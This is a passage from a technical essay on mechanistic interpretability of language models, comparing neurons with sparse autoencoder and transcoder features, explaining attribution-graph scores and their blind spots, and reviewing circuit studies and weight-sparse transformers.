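Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve. Learned features divide this curve into pieces, and each feature is most active around a particular count. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such features in Gemma 3 4B and found that seven of the eight clearest each rose and fell with a single neuron. The curve can therefore be spread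 over many neurons even though each neuron covers an identifiable stretch of it.

Some codes also can't be separated by any flat subspace. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, an older design, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks stored the token at each position at a different scale, much as the number 352 stores three digits. Each token can be recovered, just as the middle digit can be read from 352, but it has no direction of its own, so a search limited to linear maps would miss it. A failed linear search therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks the information, though these networks were tiny and don't show that large language models use such codes.

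### Neurons or learned features?

Distributed alignment search requires researchers to name a variable in advance. To find features without doing so, they usually train a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a few directions out of a large learned set. A transcoder is similar, but it approximates an MLP layer's output from its input. An explanation then names these learned features, though they never reproduce the original activations exactly. The argument for accepting this error is that a list of neurons would be much longer and impossible to read.

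Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the first half of that case. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of learned features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because many measured neurons at the output of the MLP layer, after a matrix has mixed their activations together. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with learned features.

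Two hundred neurons may still be too many to understand. Arora and colleagues also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to 257 neurons. They picked out by hand 23 neurons whose automatic descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group never altered the top answer. The readable explanation contains 9% of the traced neurons. Arora and colleagues list the size of the full circuits as a limitation.

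Many learned features are also nearly the same as individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features in 13 transcoders with the neurons of the layers they approximate, counting a match when both the input weights and the output weights pointed in nearly the same direction. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, matching features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Matching features were also more reliable. When they trained two transcoders with about 256,000 features each from different random starting points, only some 20,400 features appeared in both, and 12,600 of those matched a neuron. Matching features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the real layer responds to small changes in its input.

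In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. According to the summary in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. The car feature did spread into dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the combination was never a stored feature. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, and calls his view a working hypothesis. Among the critics quoted in the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers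 understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. However, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

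Nobody could read a list of 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues' list has only 200, but the two results are consistent because they cover different behavior. The 200 neurons explain the choice between two forms of a verb, on sentences built from templates, with everything else held at its average. The 286,000 neurons preserve all of the model's predictions on ordinary text. Explaining only a narrow contrast makes the list much shorter but leaves out most of what the network did to produce the sentence.

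The meaning of a neuron also depends on whether it is judged by what activates it or by what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged by the texts that activate it, this neuron has several meanings, but it adds the same thing to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be described in terms of them.

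Learned features remain better than neurons for some purposes. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they took the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 76% of the features and almost none of the neurons. Matches between features and neurons are also much rarer in early layers, and neurons become harder to interpret when their weaker activations count too. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer respond, and each also responds to other things. A transcoder combines a few neurons into a feature that responds only to "red".

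Naming the three neurons would be accurate for that output, but it would suggest that the model was also processing their other meanings. Naming the combination is better if later components respond to it as a unit, the same requirement that applied to the direction (0.6, 0.8). Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents "red" or the two-word phrases as features, because a transcoder can learn a combination that the original network never uses.

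## How much do graphs of learned features leave out?

Learned features never reproduce a layer's activations exactly, so an explanation that names them always leaves something out. An attribution graph, which is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt led to one output, shows whatever the features missed as separate nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing*. The separate nodes make it possible to calculate what share of an output comes from known causes. But that share can be high even when the graph omits the step that decided the answer, as it would for the Mary and John sentence.

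### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $a$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on active features. The learned features describe what a layer's activations contain, but not what the next MLP does with them.

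A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Models often amplify the same information in several consecutive layers. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, needs a copy of the same feature in each of those layers, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature.

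The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. These errors build up when the transcoder replaces every MLP at once. With this replacement, the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

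### Building the graph

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that its activations and logits on that prompt exactly match the original model's. They run the original model and save its attention patterns, the divisors from its layer normalisation, and the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They then hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed and add the differences back as constants.

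With attention and normalisation frozen, every route from one feature's output to another feature's input is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's input, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Each feature thus has a complete attribution in the additive sense, but part of the credit may go to an error.

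The graph has nodes for tokens, features, errors and logits. The error nodes are the saved differences. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes error nodes as sources, like the input tokens, so no edges lead into them. An error node shows how strongly something unexplained affected a feature, but not what it was or where it came from.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the right initial in each position, which in turn feed into features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain.

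### The replacement and completeness scores

To calculate how much the errors matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. The matrix $A$ holds the results, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Its square gives the strength of all two-step paths, its cube that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is therefore in

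$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose a logit takes 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature takes 0.7 of its input from a token and 0.3 from another error node.

| Source | Direct influence on the logit | Influence through the feature | Total in $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Token | 0 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Error at the feature | 0 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
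| Error at the logit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the tokens to the logit. Here it is 0.56, and the other 0.44 begins at error nodes.

The completeness score gives partial credit. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the logit. The logit itself has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, so the score is

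$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.36}{1.8} \approx 0.76.$$

This is a different property from knockout completeness, since it involves no ablation and concerns a single prompt.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average across Ameisen and colleagues' evaluation prompts.

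Path length helps explain why the two scores differ so much. If 79% of every node's input came from features or tokens, a two-step path would keep 62% of the influence and a four-step path 39%. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Merging repeated features shortens paths, so it raises the replacement score even if each step is no better explained.

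Taking absolute values can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −5 to a logit and an error node contributes +1. The features cancel, so the logit's entire value comes from the error. But the error accounts for only 1/11 of the absolute total, so the replacement score is 0.91 if the features are fully explained.

### What pruning removes

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential parts. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, considers at most 7,500 features by default. Like Ameisen and colleagues, it then keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence on the output and enough edges for 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.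 On another acronym prompt, this gave:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for most of the score, and going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only 0.04 to it. A graph small enough to study loses about a third of the score.

The diagrams in Ameisen and colleagues' case studies are smaller still. The researchers select parts of the pruned graph by hand and group similar features into "supernodes". They chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Leaving these features out is reasonable if the question is why the model gave one number and not another, since they would be active in either case. But a score for the full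 graph doesn't apply to the diagram. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts attribution graphs, has scores for hand-made subgraphs. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores include only the influence that passes through the grouped features.

### What is in the error?

Part of the error comes from concepts that the transcoder has no feature for. Ameisen and colleagues expect this to happen most on unusual text. In their example, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal, but the researchers could not trace them back to the words that had caused them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing with researchers from five organisations who had replicated and extended the method,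 also report that errors often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

Part of a sparse autoencoder's error is systematic. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did. A larger set of features may therefore reduce the average error but still leave the same prompts poorly explained.

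Reducing reconstruction error doesn't always produce a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that adding a linear shortcut to per-layer transcoders lowered this error but usually didn't reduce the amount of unexplained influence. The shortcut may carry forward errors from earlier layers, which don't count toward the replacement score. In another experiment, training GPT-2's transcoders to match the full model's predictions as well as its activations reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

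Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch when they kept only each layer's most active neurons and trained a linear correction to the layer outputs. The reduced model predicted the original model's next tokens better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations worse. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct must therefore have little effect on the output. This means we can't infer from an error of 11.5% how much of the cause is missing, because the missing part could be mostly irrelevant or could contain the one signal that determined the answer.

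### Does the model respond as the graph predicts?

The corrected replacement matches the original on one prompt because Ameisen and colleagues added back everything it got wrong, so the match may not hold under other conditions. To test whether the two models work the same way, they changed an activation in both and compared the effects.

One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over several layers, the directions diverged further, and the sizes of the changes could differ drastically. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but did slightly worse on this test. A graph may therefore be fairly reliable about a feature's effects on the next few layers but much less reliable about its effects on distant ones.

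Shabalin and Piotrowski tested single layers of Gemma 3 4B by comparing how the outputs of the MLP and its transcoder change when their input changes slightly. The transcoder for one late layer scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. A transcoder can evidently learn to approximate an MLP's outputs without matching how they change with the input.

Coarser tests on whole groups of features have gone better. Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. It looks as if the model had added 9 to itself (9+9=18). By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92 (6+6=12), but the model answered 91. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences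 another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation.

The experimenters held attention fixed in these tests, so direct effects between features were almost guaranteed to match the graph, and only indirect effects could really test it. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the network's answer, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

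A graph can have higher completeness and replacement scores but less accurate edges. Der and colleagues made graphs for 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. As the conversations got longer, both scores rose, but the edge weights became worse at predicting the effects of interventions. The scores measure how much influence the graph assigns to known nodes, and the graph can assign that influence incorrectly.

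### Why attention went where it did

The graphs keep attention patterns frozen, so they don't show why the model attends to one word rather than another, and neither score reflects this omission. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but doesn't show that the model attends to that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on option B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

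The Mary and John sentence would have the same problem. In GPT-2 small, the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads steer their attention away from "John". An attribution graph would show information moving from "Mary" to the output, but would treat the name movers' attention to "Mary" as given. The steps that detect the repeated name and use it to redirect attention would be missing, although they are the main reason the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The graph would have no error node for these missing steps, so its replacement score could be close to 1.

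Attention scores can be divided among features, but the contributions belong to pairs. Before the softmax, a head's score for one position attending to another is, up to a constant scaling factor,

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^\top M v_j),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms. Errors also multiply: if the features supplied 80% of the relevant signal on each side, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may share the work, so studying one head at a time could be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues mention a proposed extension that accounts for attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models when they wrote.

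### Features that mattered by staying off

The graph contains only active features, but a feature can also matter because something kept it off. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has features that promote answers like "I can't answer that", and that features for familiar names suppress these "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The default graph omits both these features and their suppression.

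Comparing two prompts can reveal relevant inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about familiar and unfamiliar names, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This method requires a good guess about what to change in the prompt. They also suggest ablating the active features one at a time to see which inactive ones turn on, similar to the search for backup heads. An unguided search would have to consider tens of millions of inactive features.

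Even among active features, the edges don't show what would happen if one cause were missing. Suppose a feature receives 1 from each of two sources. It needs both if its threshold is 1.5 (an AND relation), but either is enough if its threshold is 0.5 (an OR relation). The graph has the same two edges in both cases. It correctly includes both sources of an OR, but the reader needs the threshold to know whether either alone would have been enough.

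### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths, but they may remove steps that the original model performs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in layer 1. This shortening is useful if the later features only amplify the earlier ones. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't contain this interaction, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the interaction happens in the original model.

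A small example shows why training can favour the shortcut. Suppose a network's first layer checks whether exactly one of two switches, $a$ and $b$, is on. The second layer checks whether that is true and a third switch, $c$, is also on. When $a$ and $c$ are on and $b$ is off, a transcoder that follows the network uses two features, one in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single first-layer feature for "$a$ on, $b$ off, $c$ on" that writes the correct output for both layers. The outputs are identical, but in the cross-layer transcoder the second layer's output no longer depends on the first layer's result.

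The sparsity penalty is lower for this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If every output has length 1, a feature that writes to two layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features have a total of 2. (The penalty passes each length through a tanh function, which doesn't change which option has the lower penalty.) The shortcut needs four features instead of three to cover every setting of the switches, but inactive features add nothing to the penalty.

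It is uncertain how often this happens in language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open cross-layer transcoders and found that the features that wrote most strongly to later layers were the least similar to any neuron in the model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. Shorter paths also raise the replacement score, so I would not treat a cross-layer transcoder's higher score as evidence that it describes the mechanism better.

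Transcoders can also obscure how the model arranges information. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric relationships. The attribution graphs for addition instead contain features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A graph may correctly trace how the model calculates 36 + 59, but describing how it adds any two numbers requires comparing many prompts.

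### Changing what the nodes represent

Der and colleagues deliberately gave up some detail to make the graphs more manageable. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, so that each feature describes a turn instead of a token. They estimated that a ten-turn conversation with 250 tokens would have about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers instead of 128,000. In a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, they traced the output back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, while graphs with token-level features led to unrelated concepts such as "JSON". But averaging removes information about individual words, and the turn-level features had lower completeness and replacement scores than token-level ones.

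Researchers can also build the graph from the MLP's own neurons. If it includes all of them, there is no reconstruction error and the replacement score is 1, although the attention patterns remain unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested smaller graphs, with 10 to 100 active nodes per token, and found that one widely used set of transcoders, Gemma Scope, scored higher than neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

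They also tried initializing a transcoder's features to the directions of neurons instead of random directions. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose input direction was close to a neuron's after training from 11% to 92%. This ties the features more closely to parts that exist in the model, but we still have to choose between a small graph with unexplained causes and a complete one with thousands of neurons.

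## What if hundreds of components each do a little of the work?

A list of neurons can be long for two reasons. Several neurons may jointly encode one piece of information, in which case an explanation can name the direction they share. Or many components may do the same job separately, each adding a small amount to the answer. A description of that job is still short, but an explanation that leaves out any of the components misses part of the effect.

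### Ninety heads that look up a label

The clearest example comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, in which Andrew Gao and William Gao studied how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Each example has a short sentence, an arrow and a label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The last line has a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model can only learn what they stand for from the examples.

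Most measurements are from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and 1,152 attention heads. Heads in its middle layers copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment) to the position of the label that follows it. At the final arrow, two heads supply much of the information about the new sentence's class. About ninety "reader" heads then attend to the labels of sentences in that class and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent examples.

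The researchers measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference. The margin is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

To test the circuit, they kept the named heads and, at the final arrow, replaced every other head's output with that head's output on another prompt that used the same pair of labels. The model ran normally at all earlier positions, so the test covers how it looks up the label but not how it stored the examples.

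| Heads kept at the final arrow | Margin with symbols (foo, bar) | Margin with rare words (zorp, quil) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| about 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| none | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the named ones, and keeping them was no better than keeping none. The 79 named heads clearly do much of the work. The researchers say that these heads keep about 60% of the margin, though the table gives 59% for rare words and only 49% for symbols. (Replacing the other heads' outputs with averages instead gives 77% and 60%.)

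More than half of the loss comes from heads in the first 20 layers. The researchers removed each of the 640 heads there individually, and for 636 of them the margin changed by less than 0.02 nats. They describe the early layers' contribution as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each. Including a few more heads in the explanation would barely reduce the loss.

The larger circuit has 110 extra heads, which the researchers found using meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". With them, it did better than the intact model by 0.89 nats on symbols and 1.26 on rare words, because the late heads still outside the circuit lowered the margin on balance and replacing their outputs raised it. The search made this likely, since it mainly looked for heads whose removal lowered the margin.

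The researchers call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, and they have good evidence that few helpful heads are missing from those layers. But the circuit makes the right symbol about 4.2 times as probable as the wrong one, while the intact model makes it only 1.7 times as probable. An explanation of how strongly the model prefers its answer would also have to include the components that weaken this preference, which the circuit leaves out.

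### Why the circuit fails minimality

No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model. The most important head is one of the two that represent the new sentence's class, and removing it reduces performance by 0.14 nats. Removing the most important reader reduces it by 0.09. Removing twenty readers together reduces it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. The researchers therefore say their account departs from minimality. They didn't run Wang and colleagues' more lenient test, which requires only that a head matter after some others are removed, so the circuit might still pass it.

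They explain the large number of heads by how little each one can write. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least

$$\lceil 1.3 / 0.2 \rceil = 7$$

heads. This rules out a single responsible head, but it doesn't explain why there are ninety readers. When the new sentence changes class, the margin swings by about 1.3 nats, and it takes 14 heads to account for half of the direct effect and 46 to account for 80%.

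If the readers were interchangeable, amplifying a few of them should make up for losing the rest. The researchers removed seventeen of twenty readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on rare words. Multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The seventeen must therefore carry some information that the three lack. The readers differ in this way from the ten identical neurons in the earlier example, where any six were as good as any other six.

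The task doesn't require so many heads. When the researchers trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters on a synthetic version, it needed only one or two readers. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head among the 288 they tested changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats. For populations like these, it seems best to describe the heads' shared job, give their number and combined effect, and say how much of the answer they leave unexplained.

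### How faithfulness grows with size

A similar pattern appears when researchers build a circuit by adding the most important connections first. Hanna and colleagues score such circuits with a normalised measure of faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ is the circuit's, and $m_\emptyset$ is the score when the whole model has corrupted activations. They report that $F$ rises quickly from 0 as the circuit grows, but reaches 1 only after the addition of many weak edges.

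Suppose that ten edges each contribute 0.08 to a total of 1, and 200 others each contribute 0.001. The ten strong edges alone give a faithfulness of 0.8. Reaching 0.85 takes 60 edges, 0.95 takes 160, and 1 takes all 210. After the first ten, there is no natural place to stop. The choice of weak edges is also arbitrary, since any 50 of them would raise faithfulness to 0.85.

Hanna and colleagues stop at a threshold of 0.85 to avoid this long tail. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the circuits that met it contained on average 0.71% of the edges for subject–verb agreement and 3% for a question about the colours of objects. The threshold is a sensible convention for comparing circuits across tasks, which was their purpose, but it makes the circuits incomplete by design.

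### What a score above 1 means

The measure can also exceed 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentence openings that can be read in two ways. "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma or with "was". In Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, they selected the learned features with the largest estimated effects on the model's choice between the two continuations.

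The circuit for the first kind of sentence had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20, so it reproduced a fifth of the model's preference. The circuit for the second kind had only 65 features but scored 3.48. Hanna and Mueller think it probably lacked many of the features that favour the comma. Omitting them can raise the score because the measure depends only on the features' net effect. For example, if some features in the model add 10 to a logit difference and others subtract 8, the net effect is 2. If a circuit includes features that add 8 but only features that subtract 1, its net effect is 7, and its score is 7 divided by 2, or 3.5.

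By the same arithmetic, a circuit with 5 of the support and 3 of the opposition would score exactly 1 despite missing half of the support and more than half of the opposition. A score near 1 is therefore only weak evidence of completeness when large effects cancel. As Hanna and Mueller added weaker features, the score moved towards 1, but not steadily. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and thousands in the larger Gemma 2 2B, too many to label by hand.

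The small circuits still contained real causes of the model's behaviour. Hanna and Mueller reversed Pythia-70m's preferences on a benchmark of about 15,900 sentences by changing some of the features they could interpret. A circuit can therefore be enough to control a behaviour even if it omits most of the features that shape that behaviour.

### Training networks to have fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network in a way that limits small contributions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

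They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

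On more complex tasks, some of the many small contributions return. Gao and colleagues' account of how a model closes nested lists uses six channels, but leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They also report that some concepts are still spread across several nodes that have other functions too.

Small circuits can also make the computation look more concentrated than it is. In the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program mostly replicated the finding of smaller circuits, but suspected that layer normalisation was making them look sufficient. Suppose 50 nodes each write 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 5, and layer normalisation divides this by 10 to give 0.5. A circuit with only ten of these nodes writes a total of 1, but the result is still 0.5 if removing everything else shrinks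 the divisor to 2. When the researcher held the divisors at their original values, the circuits needed to reach the same accuracy became much larger.

The post's experiments used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' mean ablation. With mean ablation, matching "he" or "she" to a name took around 100 nodes. This objection concerns the method for extracting circuits, and the sparse models may still be easier to understand than dense ones.

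### Limiting how many neurons are active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each position can affect the output.

The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". When all but 11 of the MLP neurons were set to zero, "eat" kept 95% of that probability. Some of the neurons in this 11-neuron circuit respond to words in the prompt, some to hunger or to named characters, and some promote verbs such as "eat". When the 11 were removed from the full model, "eat" kept 20% of its original probability. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient to predict "eat", but the rest of the model can still give the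 word some probability without it.

On 15 further prompts, 14 circuits reached the same faithfulness with at most 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12. These counts cover only MLP neurons, so they don't measure how many attention heads the predictions need. Each circuit also explains only one prediction, so it is hard to compare with a circuit for a whole task.

### What sparsity costs, and whether the findings carry over

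Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, making more of them zero improves interpretability but makes the model worse at predicting text. A larger model can be both more interpretable and better at predicting text, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this limit and the extra computation as problems. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train the most capable models with sparse weights.

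Limiting the number of active neurons seems to require a smaller increase in model size, at least on children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues' model had MLPs eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same prediction error. Across the 35 models they trained, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required MLPs about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error constant. It isn't yet clear from these small models whether the same trade-off would hold for a large general-purpose one.

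Some findings do carry over to dense models. Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists averages a signal over all preceding tokens, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal. Long lists did make the sparse model fail, and dense models of similar ability failed too. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

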